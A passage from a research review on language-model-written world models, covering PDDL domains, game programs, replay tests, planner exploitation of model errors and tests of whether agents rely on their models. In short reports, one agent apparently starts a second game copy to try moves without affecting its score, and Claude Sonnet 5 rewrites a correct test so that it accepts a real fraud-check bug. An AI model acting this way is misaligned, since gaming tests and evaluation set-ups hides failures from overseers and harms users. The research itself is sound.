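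Huang and Zhang check one plan per problem instead of comparing the PDDL with the reference, because there may be several good ways to write it. Their test is more lenient than plan transfer in one respect, because it misses any faulty rule that the plan doesn't expose. But it is also more demanding, because the language model has to describe the starting state and goal correctly too.

### Valid programs that describe a different game

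In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested current language models on situations involving several people. They are interested in safety calculations, such as whether an action is reversible or how much influence it leaves to humans. A program makes these calculations from the written world model, so a mistake in that model changes the answer.

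The language models had to describe each situation as a partially observable stochastic game. In such a game, several players choose actions, chance may affect what follows and each player may see only part of the state. The output was either a Python program or a list of states and transitions in JSON. Five models made 410 first attempts:

- 135 at nine small games with known rules, for which the team had written reference models
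- 135 at nine open-ended situations, such as dividing scarce resources
- 140 at 14 situations in which cultural norms matter, with and without the name of the country

The team first checked mechanical validity, meaning that a model runs, its probabilities add up to one, and its states and actions are consistent. In the game track, 134 of the 135 outputs passed. The team then measured structural fidelity, or how closely the states, actions and transitions matched those in the reference.

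#### A worked example of the score

Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces. Precision is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference supports. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

The correct plate-and-cup model has five transitions. The robot can take the cup off the plate, put it down, pick it up from the table, pick up the empty plate and put that down. Counting only exact matches, here is how three other models would score:

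| Generated model | Transitions | Matches | Coverage | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The "exists" line is missing | 7 | 5 | 100% | 71% | 0.83 |
| The robot can't pick up the plate at all | 3 | 3 | 60% | 100% | 0.75 |
| Correct, but picking up takes two steps: gripping and lifting | 8 | 2 | 40% | 25% | 0.31 |

Without the "exists" line, the robot can also lift the plate with the cup on it and put it back, which adds two transitions. This is the dangerous model, and it has the highest score. The last model is good but has the lowest score because it describes the same events in finer detail.

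The study's own calculation is more elaborate. It matches players, states and actions that have different names, accounts for probabilities and endings, and follows each game for up to three transitions from the start. But Djaffal and colleagues acknowledge that it has the same weakness with levels of detail. They tried their scoring method on ten simple models written by hand, which should all have scored close to 1, but three scored between 0.68 and 0.78.

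#### Results on the nine games

The average F1 of the 134 valid models was 0.366, and only 28 matched the reference exactly.

| Language model | Coverage | Precision | Mean F1 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 of 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 of 27 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 of 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 of 27 |
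| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 of 27 |

Precision is lower than coverage for every language model, and Djaffal and colleagues conclude that the language models mostly add structure that the games don't have. The clearest case is a bidding game with two possible bids. The instructions ruled out inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 allowed four and produced a world model with 101 states and an F1 of 0.04. A planner using it would consider strategies that don't exist in the real game.

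The evidence for the general claim is weaker. Of the 107 outputs that didn't match exactly, 55 had extra states, 52 had extra transitions, and 99 had the wrong number of end states. Coverage is also low, so by this measure the models failed to reproduce much of the reference.

The figure of 0.366 depends a good deal on the scoring method. Under a looser method in an appendix, which compares lists of features, the five models' average scores for the same outputs range from 0.52 to 0.82. Claude Opus 5 comes last under both methods. Both penalise extra detail even when it is correct, so these scores are not enough to conclude that it understands games less well than Llama 3.3, a much older model.

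Scores depended more on the game than on the language model. Average F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.63 across games. The team attributes this to some games having several reasonable formalisations, though the five models may also share the same weaknesses. Results also varied between identical requests. Each model tried each game three times, and all three attempts matched the reference in only 4 of the 45 model-game combinations.

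A validity check during generation passed only 124 of the 135 first attempts, while a later audit, which the team describes as stricter, passed 134. The paper says it never counts repaired versions, but one of its tables refers to "final" outputs. Either the two checks test for different things or the count includes some repaired programs.

#### Open-ended situations

The language models had more trouble producing valid models of the open-ended situations. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time, but the other three each succeeded in only 16 or 17 of 27 attempts. The references for these situations are lists of features that a good model should have, so the F1 scores can't be compared with those for the games.

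Four of the five language models now erred mostly by leaving things out, with precision of 0.77 to 0.86 but coverage of only 0.21 to 0.38. Claude Opus 5 again included more than the others, with coverage of 0.72 and precision of 0.45. In a comparison of eleven valid world models each from Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol, all of Claude's gave at least one player a choice of actions, but only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A planner can do nothing useful with a world model that gives no player a choice, even though it passes every mechanical check.

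In the cultural situations, naming the country sometimes changed the model's structure. In one scenario, a robot in a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint without evidence. When the team set it in India, Llama 3.3 wrote a model in which the robot could go from analysing evidence to taking action in two steps. With a Native American setting in the United States, it wrote a chain of 16 states. The team collected only one output for each combination, with settings that allow random variation, so the difference may be due to chance. They don't call such changes bias, because nobody has yet judged whether they are justified.

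#### What the study leaves open

The language models worked on the games with reasoning off, and both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 might do better with it on. The team didn't plan with any of the generated models, so it is unknown how many of the 106 valid but inexact game models would have led to a bad decision. Some may be like the plate-and-cup model with two steps for picking up, and others like the one without the "exists" line.

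Human judgement could help separate them. Djaffal and colleagues have designed a procedure in which people mark what a model must, may and must not include, but they have not carried it out. For now they have an automatic checklist, which all 135 game outputs passed, including the one that failed the mechanical audit.

### Which figures can be compared

The strictest results in these studies, along with those of the 2026 feedback study, look remarkably similar:

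| What the language model wrote | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| One action in a correct domain (Llama 2 70B, 2024) | Tested plans transfer both ways | 25% |
| A whole domain, with two examples and syntax corrections (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2025) | Researchers found no error | 24% |
| A whole domain, with feedback from known plans and landmarks (gpt-5-mini, 2026) | Tested plans transfer both ways | 21% |
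| A game with several players (five models, 2026) | Same structure for three transitions | 21% |

These shares do not rule out improvement over the two years, because the tasks became much harder and the tests differ in strictness. Plan transfer accepts any set of rules that allows the same plans, while the structural test can reject a correct model for being too detailed. The shares also cannot be compared with the 59 errors that Guan and colleagues' experts marked in GPT-4's domains, which is a count of individual mistakes.

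The kinds of error are also hard to compare, because the same mistake can count as an omission or an addition. Leaving a precondition out of the text, as with the missing "exists" line, adds transitions to the model. Hu and colleagues found mostly omissions, and Djaffal and colleagues found mostly additions in games.

Comparisons within a study are much more reliable because the task and the test stay the same. Each of these studies found a large gap, in at least some settings, between the share of models that run and the share that are correct. The gap ranges from almost nothing, when the description spells out every rule of a simple domain, to more than 60 percentage points.

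Progress over time is visible only where researchers gave old and new models the same test. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher did this for the easier task of repairing damaged domains, and the best new model did far better than any from 2025.

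## What passing a replay test shows and does not show

Most systems that write code world models accept a program once it reproduces every recorded transition. WorldCoder applies this rule while it acts, and Lehrach's team applied it to five recorded games before play began. Without a reference model, the recorded transitions are often the only evidence for checking a program.

Sometimes no program meets the standard. *CASSANDRA* (2026) describes running WorldCoder's program search on a fixed record from an environment that involves chance. Even for the variables that chance did not affect, the search stopped improving after 22 rounds, when its best program explained 86.7% of the transitions.

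A program that passes a replay test has matched only what the test compares. The agent in *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) uses a replay test like WorldCoder's, but the test compares only selected properties of each state, so it misses mistakes in the others. Dong and colleagues chose between candidate programs by how often each put the player on the right pixel, so they could have chosen a program that put the enemies in the wrong places.

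A program could also pass by listing the recorded transitions one by one, but a planner couldn't use it to predict what happens in any other state. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tries to prevent this by repeatedly prompting the language model to replace special cases with shared rules, but doesn't measure how much this helps.

"Verified" can mean a much weaker check. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), a program must parse, run without breaking conditions the user has declared, and optionally survive criticism by another language model. This check accepted every program written by a small language model with 3 billion parameters, although none had every branch of the rules right. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that passing does not certify the rules as correct.

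### Why planners run into a model's mistakes

Recorded transitions often come from random moves or an agent's early attempts, whereas a planner searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result. If the model wrongly predicts that a sequence will succeed, the planner is likely to choose it.

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 plans, ten of which would work, and the model correctly predicts whether a plan will work 99% of the time. The model will predict success for about ten good plans and about ten of the 990 bad ones. A planner that picks at random from the plans predicted to succeed will fail about half the time, although the model is 99% accurate. It will fail more often if it prefers short plans and the model's mistakes create shortcuts, as the missing "exists" line does in the plate-and-cup example.

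A world model with that mistake could easily pass a replay test if the record contains only actions that succeeded. To expose the mistake, the test has to include failed attempts or compare the lists of legal actions.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often planners exploit errors in neural networks that predict the future from images. One of their planners tries 300 action sequences per round and bases the next round on the 30 with the best predicted results. In a task that involves moving through a door between two rooms, its plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds. After 30 rounds they solved 39%, although the predicted results had kept improving, and after 60 rounds they solved 28%.

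The team tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Scores based on the model's own predictions hardly distinguished the failing plans from the working ones, so the team had to carry out the plans to find the failures. Faulty position labels in the training data caused some of the failures in the two-room task. These rates don't apply to programs, whose mistakes tend to be a few wrong rules rather than small errors everywhere. But any planner that selects plans by their predicted results will favour plans that look good because of the model's errors, whatever kind of model it uses.

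### One missing rule

Aguilar Martín studied the problem in code world models. Small versions of GPT-5.4 wrote programs from a game's rules and records of about 40 games of random moves, and a program passed if it reproduced every transition in those same games. An agent then chose its moves by running Monte Carlo tree search on the program, and played against an opponent that ran the same search on the true rules.

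The replay test worked well at first. Two language models each wrote five programs for each of three games with complete rules: the six-by-six tic-tac-toe and the chess-like game that Lehrach's team had used, and Trike, an abstract board game. Of the 30 programs, 23 passed, and these were right about practically every state that the planner visited. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín compared a program that had passed with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable states and found no difference that could affect play. In games this small, random moves reach most of the states that matter, so the test misses few mistakes.

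The test is likely to miss a rule that matters in skilled play only if the rule is rare in random play. Such rules were hard to find. In Connect Four, every invented rule that strongly affected a planner's results also decided at least 12% of random games, so 40 random games would almost certainly have exposed it.

The chess-like game offered a better opportunity. Only 3% of games between random players reached the limit of 100 moves, compared with 43% of games between planners. Aguilar Martín added a rule that the player with more pieces wins if a game reaches the limit with both generals alive. Such games were previously draws. The new rule decided 76 of 3,000 games between random players, or 2.5%. Aguilar Martín reports that it decides about half of the games between planners, which is hard to reconcile with only 43% of those games reaching the limit.

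The win rates below count a draw as half a win:

| Model that the agent searched | Attempts that passed the replay test | Win rate against the true rules |
|---|---|---|
| The true rules (baseline) | | 0.495 |
| Handwritten, without the new rule | | 0.404 |
| Written by GPT-5.4-mini from rules that omit it | 9 of 20 | 0.345 |
| Written by GPT-5.4-mini from the complete rules | 20 of 20 | 0.471 |

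The first two rows come from 2,400 games each, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The handwritten model implements the old game exactly, so the new rule accounts for the whole difference of 0.091. The model passes the replay test with 100% accuracy whenever none of the sampled games triggers the rule. If an agent using the model is a piece behind in a long game, it will treat the game as a safe draw when it is about to lose.

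The third row is more realistic because a language model wrote the programs. In ten of the 20 attempts, the sample included a game that the new rule decided, and none of those programs passed. In the other ten, the sample happened to contain no such game, and nine of the programs passed. All nine did worse in play than the baseline. They lost more than the handwritten model did, presumably because they had other mistakes too.

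The agent did poorly despite the model's high average accuracy, which hid a mistake that often decided the game. The handwritten equivalent of the model was right about at least 98% of the states the planner visited, because fewer than 1% were at the move limit with unequal pieces.

In this single-author preprint about small games, Aguilar Martín searched for a rule that would cause the problem. The preprint shows that a program can pass a replay test and still play badly, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens with rules that weren't chosen to cause it.

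### How many games would expose the rule

The chance of missing a rule is easy to calculate. Call the probability that one random game triggers the rule its rarity, *r*. A single game fails to trigger it with probability 1 − r. If the games are independent, the probability that all N of them fail to trigger it is (1 − r)^N. In that case a program without the rule can pass, and the agent's win rate falls by the play cost, which was 0.091 here. If any game triggers the rule, the program fails the test and the agent never uses it. The expected harm is therefore:

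expected harm = play cost × (1 − r)^N

With a rarity of 2.5%, the formula gives:

| Random games tested | Chance that none triggers the rule | Expected fall in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 80 | 13% | 0.012 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0006 |

Only new games count towards N, because checking a revised program against the same 40 games ten times gives no more protection than checking it once.

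If a program passes 200 random games, we can say with 95% confidence that its mistakes show up in no more than 1.5% of random games. A program whose mistakes show up in more than a fraction ε of random games would pass N of them with a probability below e^(−εN), which is 5% when ε is about 3/N. The bound holds only if the program was finished before anyone drew the games. If the language model wrote the program to fit those games, passing them is weaker evidence.

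However, a planner may encounter the mistake far more often than a random player. Aguilar Martín proves that the play cost can't exceed the probability that the planner's search consults the wrong part of the model during a game. If a game is played twice with the same random numbers, once with the true model and once with the faulty one, every move is the same until the search reaches something on which the models differ. Only games in which this happens can end differently. In one set of games between planners, 28% reached the move limit, which is more than enough to allow a play cost of 0.091.

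The formula assumes that missing a rule harms play by the same amount however rare the rule is. Raising the move limit from 30 to 100 gave some support for this. The share of random games that reached the limit fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of planners' games that did so stayed between 18% and 28%. But this evidence comes from one game and one planner. In another environment, a rule might be rare for planners as well as random players, and missing it would then matter less.

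### Showing the language model what it missed

A program can still lack a rule after the language model writing it has been given transitions that demonstrate the rule. Aguilar Martín provided such transitions in a series of repair attempts. After 54 of them from real games and 12 rounds of correction, programs by GPT-5.4-mini and the larger GPT-5.4 were both 95.9% accurate, but neither contained the rule. Positions constructed by hand reduced the larger model's accuracy to 0.4%. When GPT-5.4-mini received the rule in words, its first program was correct and played as well as the baseline.

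Each of these repairs was a single attempt, but a larger experiment had the same outcome. The two language models wrote 120 programs from samples that started with 40, 120 or 200 games, with new games drawn in every round of correction. All 120 programs omitted the rule. Aguilar Martín then found that the error messages had been cut off and never included the correct result. After this was fixed, all 12 new programs still omitted the rule. Nine of them were about 99.9% accurate, and the missing rule was their only remaining error.

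The paper concludes that language models translate the rules they are given and do not infer missing ones. That seems too broad. GPT-4 learned WorldCoder's invented teleporter rule from transitions, and agents that play ARC-AGI-3 have to infer every rule because they are given none. In a small additional test with Claude Sonnet, the model noticed the conflicting results but decided that calling the game a draw "already matched the specification". It may have been able to see the pattern but given the written rules more weight than the record. If so, a model is most likely to miss an unstated rule when the description it is given looks complete. Aguilar Martín allows that stronger models or coding agents may do better.

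The examples were still useful for detection, because every program that left out the rule failed whenever the test included it. Accepting such a program because it scores 99.9% would be a mistake, since one important rule may account for the entire remaining 0.1%.

### A wrong guess about hidden information

In games with hidden information, the program also needs a function that infers what the player can't see, like the one Gemini wrote for Lehrach's card games. Aguilar Martín invented a game called Beacon to show that this function can pass its own test and still make an agent play badly.

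Each player in Beacon has a secret type, 0 or 1. For eight turns, each player chooses between two moves, one that is safe and one that loses immediately. Which move is safe depends on the player's own type and the turn number. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type, which the moves have revealed by then. If only one player guesses correctly, that player wins. Otherwise the game is a draw.

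A player who knows the rules always survives, but two random players both survive only about once in 65,536 games. Aguilar Martín hand-edited a correct function for working out the opponent's type so that it gave the opposite answer in the final round. In 2,000 random games, the test checked the edited function 8,156 times and found no mistakes. The agent using it then lost all 1,200 games against an opponent with the correct function. When both sides had the correct function, all 1,200 games were draws.

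The formula gives almost the maximum harm here. The play cost is exactly 0.5, and there is a 97% chance that none of 2,000 random games reaches the final round, so the expected harm is 0.485. Beacon is an artificial game and no language model wrote the faulty function, so the example proves only that such a failure is possible.

Some evidence also comes from a program that GPT-5.4 wrote for a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. The model received the ordinary rules, without that restriction. Its program passed the transition test perfectly, but the program's function for what a player sees was right only 2% of the time. Testing on more games would not have revealed the error, because the transition test never calls that function. Lehrach's team avoided this gap by testing the players' observations separately.

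### Testing where the planner will go

The available remedies differ in what they require:

| Remedy | What someone needs to have | Use in a new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Test the program on states that the planner visits | A working copy of the true environment | Only after the agent has been there |
| Search for states where the program is wrong | A working copy that can start from any state | None |
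| Complete the written rules | Knowledge of the missing rule | Only if somebody knows it |
| Compare prediction and outcome at each real step | Observations of what happens | Yes |

In Beacon, testing the program on states the planner reaches is very effective. Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by the planner using the true rules. That game reached the final round and exposed four mistakes. Using the true rules mattered because a planner misled by the faulty program might have avoided the states where the program was wrong. The test must also reject a program for a single mismatch, since average accuracy on the planner's states was high even in the chess-like game.

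Aguilar Martín also gives a guarantee for mixed samples. If half of 2,000 new games come from the trusted planner and the program passes them all, then with 95% confidence its mistakes show up in at most 0.3% of that planner's games. The guarantee doesn't cover a different planner, which might reach different game states.

Adversarial search doesn't depend on a particular planner. It explores the true game, deepest states first, and stops when the program gives a wrong answer. In Beacon, it found the mistake after exploring 17 states. But Beacon leaves only one path to explore, because every unsafe move ends the game. In most games the number of paths grows exponentially, so a search that ends before covering them all, without finding a mistake, is weak evidence that the program is correct.

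Video games make it easy to test a program during planning because an emulator can save the game's state and run an action from there. Dong and colleagues measured their programs' accuracy on fixed recorded states, then again on the states that the agent reached while planning. At each of those states, they compared the predicted and real results of every possible action. They also reported accuracy for the chosen actions alone, which could show whether the planner tends to choose actions whose results the program predicts incorrectly.

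*VisualPatchWorld* (2026) warns that low error on single steps does not guarantee a usable search. In one of its settings, the program scores every candidate plan and the true simulator rescores the best 30%. This should remove many plans that score well only because of an error in the program. But anyone who has the true simulator could plan with it directly, so the program is useful there mainly for saving computation. Tests that need the true simulator are more useful for comparing methods on a benchmark than for sending a robot into an unfamiliar kitchen.

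Completing the written rules requires no simulator, and it gave the best results in the chess-like game. When the rules were complete, all 20 of GPT-5.4-mini's programs passed and played nearly as well as the baseline. But a missing rule is hard to notice, because a replay test can't detect it if it is also absent from the record.

### Comparing each prediction with what happens

An agent in a new environment can still check its program as it acts. Rodionov built a tool to do this in ARC-AGI-3, where the agent is given neither the rules nor a reference model. Like Schema's harness, the tool compares the program's prediction with the real result after each step and stops the plan if they differ.

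This moves the test to the states that the planner reaches, which a random sample may miss. Courtis and colleagues use the term "goal-directed falsification" for optimistic planning like WorldCoder's, because a failed plan exposes a mistake that matters for the task. When a prediction fails, their agent abandons the plan and briefly collects related counterexamples, so that the language model has more than one to use when repairing the program.

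However, the check detects an error only after the action. If the robot lifts the plate with the cup on it, the comparison will show that the model predicted the cup would stay where it was. The first cup will already have broken, but the robot can avoid breaking another. In the chess-like game, the agent would learn about the missing rule when it lost a game it expected to draw, and the repair experiments suggest that the language model might not add the rule even then. Stopping at the first mismatch is therefore most useful where mistakes do little harm or a later step would have made things worse.

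A comparison also can't reveal a mistake about something the agent never observes, such as cards that an opponent never shows. And it misses rules that are too strict. If the program doesn't allow lifting a plate with a cup on it, the planner will never choose that action, so no prediction will fail.

An agent can look for such gaps by exploring deliberately. Courtis and colleagues count the outcomes of each action the agent tries on each type of object, and use these counts to direct it towards interactions that it has rarely tested or that gave mixed results. Without this guidance, the agent's average score on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games fell from 78.4% to 58.2%, often because it never discovered a mechanism it needed. Courtis and colleagues note that even a perfect replay record guarantees nothing about objects the agent hasn't encountered.

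Rodionov suspects that some of his agent's failures began when it settled on a wrong program too early and kept refining it instead of considering alternatives. He suggests, but has not yet tested, having several agents write rival programs while only one agent acts. If two programs fit the whole record but predict different results for an action, trying that action would show which one is wrong.

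Checks of this kind also depend on whether the agent uses them. Rodionov prompts the language model to send its plans through the comparison tool and to fix any mismatch before continuing, but the model can also send actions straight to the game. If it does, the program may pass every replay test without having been used to choose the action.

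## Whether the agent's actions depend on the written model

An agent's actions depend on its written model to the extent that changing the model would change what the agent does. This dependence varies widely between the systems described so far, mainly because they differ in what picks the next action.

### Four arrangements

An agent's actions depend most on the written model when a planner that reads only the model chooses every action. LLM+P, TheoryCoder and the game-playing agent from Lehrach's team work this way. WorldCoder comes close, since it acts at random only one time in twenty.

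The agent's actions depend less on the written model when a language model writes the plan and the written model is used only to check it. Guan and colleagues tried this with VAL as the checker, and 48% of the household tasks succeeded, compared with 95% when a planner searched the same domain. A check can block an action but can't suggest one, so the written model affects the agent's actions only when the language model proposes something that the written model forbids. The dependence is looser in PatchWorld, where a program predicts the result of each proposed action but the language model makes the choice and can disregard the predictions.

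In a third group of systems, the model is a tool that the agent may consult. Schema's language model can search its program or act without doing so. The agent in *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) can build, repair, use or bypass its program. The planner passes any route it finds to the language model as advice. The agent in Rodionov's first paper could also bypass its tool for checking plans.

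An agent's actions may depend least on the written model when the model is a file that the agent must maintain but need not use. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested three such agents and one that kept only a description in words.

Some systems don't fit into one group. *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for ARC-AGI-3 that blocks every action until the agent's program reproduces all the recorded transitions. The harness doesn't force the agent to use the program to choose its next action. The language model follows the planning steps because it is prompted to. Of the actions it chose, 92.9% followed plans it had already tried in the program, and the rest were deliberate experiments. This figure doesn't measure how much the actions depended on the program, because the language model might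 have chosen many of the same ones without the program.

### What else decides an action

Even when a planner chooses every action, several things outside the rules of the model affect what the agent does:

- The goal. GPT-4 mistranslated some of these in Guan's experiment.
- Perception. The robot's camera may miss the cup.
- The value function. Lehrach's bargaining agent judged unfinished games with a separate function. A function that gave less weight to the opponent's offers would have made the agent refuse more of them, under exactly the same rules.
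- Low-level skills. The action pick-up(cup) leaves the speed of the arm and the strength of the grip to the robot's controller, so the robot can crush the cup while following a correct plan.
- Fallback rules. These take over when the search finds nothing, and WorldCoder's occasional random moves have a similar effect.

Fallback rules can affect an agent's actions more than they appear to. Twin's planner normally searches up to eight moves ahead and examines at most 20,000 states. If the shortest route to the goal takes nine moves, the planner returns nothing, even though the program contains a solution. The harness then searches up to 14 moves ahead and ranks the states it can reach by five signs of progress, such as a colour appearing or disappearing. The language model uses the top-ranked state to guess the goal. The program predicts which states are reachable, but the harness's designers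 chose the five signs used to rank them.

The goal caused more trouble in Twin than the rules did. A planner with the wrong goal will plan for the wrong outcome, even if its rules are accurate. In one game, the program's predictions were 92.3% accurate, but the agent struggled to work out what would complete the sixth level.

An agent may also find a better source of predictions than its own model. When Rodionov audited older runs, he found that one agent had apparently started a second copy of the game, where it could try moves without affecting its score. He discarded the results from that set-up and changed the software to reject a second copy. Before the fix, the agent could have maintained its program as instructed but taken its predictions from the second copy instead.

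### A test of dependence

To measure dependence, one can change the written model, hold everything else fixed and see whether the agent's actions change as the new version predicts. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a theoretical paper, gives a similar criterion in a footnote, that an agent's behaviour must adapt when someone intervenes on its world model, but warns that using it to prove that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. A written model avoids this problem because anyone can open the file and see that it exists, so the test only has to show whether the agent uses it.

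Suppose M is the original model, M′ is the edited one, and *a*′ is something the agent should do according to M′ but not according to M. A simple measure is then:

dependence = P(*a*′ | M′) − P(*a*′ | M)

A value of 1 means the edit completely determines whether the agent does *a*′, and 0 means it makes no difference. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so estimating each probability takes several runs.

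Take the robot that has to hold the plate, and suppose it can also wipe things. Three edits to the domain would have different effects:

| Edit | A planner chooses every action | The model checks a language model's plan | The agent ignores the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the "exists" line | Picks up the plate at once | No change, if the language model already proposes moving the cup | No change |
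| Require the plate to be clean before lifting | Wipes the plate first | Rejects the plan until it includes wiping | No change |
| Add a condition to "put down" that is always true anyway | No change | No change | No change |

If the robot wipes the plate in 18 of 20 runs with the edited model and in 1 of 20 with the original, its dependence on that rule is 0.90 − 0.05, or 0.85.

The first edit alone would be a poor test. If the agent uses the model only to check plans, deleting a rule has no effect unless the language model proposes a plan that the rule would have blocked. A language model that knows cups fall off plates might also distrust the edited domain and move the cup anyway. Wiping a plate is harmless, so a robot that skips it probably hasn't used the rule that requires it. The third edit is a control. If it changes what the robot does, either the agent is reacting to the file having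 been edited at all, or the difference is due to chance.

Agents that repair their own models are harder to test. If a researcher's edit to the model contradicts a recorded transition, a replay test will expose it, and the agent may restore the old rule before acting. Twin's harness would block the agent from acting until it restored the rule. The researcher therefore has to edit a rule that the recorded transitions don't cover or switch off the repairs.

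The rules the agent originally wrote may also still be in its conversation. It can then act on them without opening the file, and editing the file will have no effect. The file would accurately describe the agent's assumptions until someone edited it. Clearing the conversation would show whether the agent goes back to the file, but it would also remove other information, so the edit would no longer be the only change.

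### Nearby evidence

No published study appears to have run this test on a world model that the acting agent wrote. Aguilar Martín came closest, by comparing planners with and without each of six rules in two board games. The planner chose every move, so the actions had to depend on the model, and the comparison measured how much each rule affected game results. It did not test whether agents that can act without their model depend on it.

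*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) altered an agent's written reasoning, rather than a world model, by inserting the agent's second-choice action. The agent switched to the inserted action every time when it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A written world model might likewise influence an agent more when the agent is unsure. If so, tests that use only obvious choices, such as taking the cup off first, could underestimate how much the agent depends on the model.

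Notes from earlier tasks can also strongly affect an agent's actions. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes agents that repaired a series of outdated software tests and wrote themselves advice about it. They then encountered a correct test that had exposed a real bug in a fraud check. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the test to accept the bug when given any of six such notes, but left the test's expected values unchanged in all 12 sessions without a note.

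But agents also ignore information they are given. In one part of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the software retrieved the correct, most recent fact in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The paper tested facts and advice rather than rules about how an environment responds, so the rates may not carry over to written world models. Even so, it isn't safe to assume that an agent will follow its own file or that it will ignore it.

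### Does requiring a program help?

Rodionov's first agent combined a program, repeated simplification and replay tests, and scored 58.12% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with GPT-5.5. That result couldn't show which parts had helped. In an experiment that ended in July 2026, Rodionov therefore compared four agents that differed only in their instructions and starting files:

- The textual agent had to describe the game's rules in words.
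- The executable agent also had to maintain a program of the game and code for planning with it.
- The simplification agent received additional prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The verification agent received those prompts too, along with a fixed structure for the program and tools for replaying the record. Its instructions were to reproduce every recorded screen exactly and run the checks after each change.

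All four were versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and could write and run Python. Each played the 25 public games once with each of two language models at two levels of reasoning effort. These are the average scores:

| Language model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Executable minus textual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | −0.62 |
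| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | +4.05 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | −7.69 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | −2.81 |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. But each game was run only once, so chance could have affected the scores a lot. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, the textual agent scored 73 and the executable agent 13 in one game, but 6 and 71 in another. Rodionov's per-game scores give a standard error of about 5.3 points for the average difference in that setting. Even the largest of the four differences is therefore less than 1.5 standard errors from zero. The experiment gives no good reason to think that the requirement helps, and only weak evidence that it does harm.

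The evidence for the verification agent is better. It came first in every setting, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if all four agents were equally good. But it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the textual agent, after weighting for price. It also differed from the simplification agent in several ways at once, so the replay tests may not explain all of its advantage. Changing the language model or its reasoning effort often made more difference than changing the type of agent.

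Rodionov then tested updated versions of the textual and verification agents with GPT-5.6 Sol. At extra-high effort, the verification agent scored 98.97 and completed all 183 levels, while the textual agent scored 92.34 and left five unfinished. At maximum effort, both completed every level, with the verification agent scoring 98.77 and the textual agent 95.97. The textual agent took 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline, and used less than a third as many weighted tokens as the verification agent. A strong language model can evidently complete these games efficiently without being required to maintain a program.

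### Usefulness and dependence

These comparisons measure how useful it is to require a program, but they don't show whether the agents' actions depended on what the programs contained. The verification agent was told to use its planner, but the software that ran the experiment neither started the planner nor checked whether the agent had used it. The tool for checking each step of a plan was still among the files, but no prompt mentioned it.

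Writing a program can raise an agent's score even if the agent never uses the program to choose its actions. Writing it may force the language model to be precise, and when the program fails to reproduce earlier moves, the language model may notice a detail on the screen that it had missed. It could then work out the next move without the program. If so, forbidding the agent to write programs would lower its score, but secretly editing a finished program might not change its actions.

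An agent can also depend on its written model without scoring higher than an agent that doesn't. Suppose one robot takes the cup off the plate because its planner requires it, and another does so because its language model knows about cups. Both succeed, so comparing their scores makes the domain look useless, even though the first robot depends on it entirely. Deleting the "exists" line from the domain would reveal the difference.

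The textual agent also had a world model, since it had a written description of the rules and could write short programs at any time. Rodionov has published the complete records of the runs, so someone could count how often each agent ran a planner before it moved. The count would put an upper limit on how many moves depended directly on a planner's search, since an agent can't follow a search it never ran. It wouldn't show what the agent would have done with a different program.

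Skoutnev and colleagues report a much larger benefit from their harness. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Twin scored 93.3, while Codex without the harness scored 61.1. Removing the harness took away the program, the replay test, the exploration guide, the planner and the step-by-step check, so the difference doesn't isolate the program's effect. Rodionov's textual agent scored nearly as high as Twin, at 92.34, with the same language model at the same effort. The set-ups differ in other ways, but this suggests that good prompts and written notes might produce most of the improvement without requiring a program.

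In one game, the agent did worse with the harness than without it. The fourth level had a hidden countdown, so Twin had to test each idea about the right order of moves in the real game. It spent 647 of its 701 actions on that level and scored 32.7. Codex alone got through five levels by trial and error and scored 44.8.

All of these scores come from public games. Rodionov cautions that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after the games and may have encountered them in training. This is less likely for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training cutoff Skoutnev and colleagues put in February 2026, a month before the games' release. The developer of the third-placed entry in ARC Prize's competition also warned that results on public games were not a reliable guide to the leaderboard, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026). The winning entry let a small language model write any Python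 code, and its developers found that it played worse with hand-crafted tools.

### Agents that can choose whether to simulate
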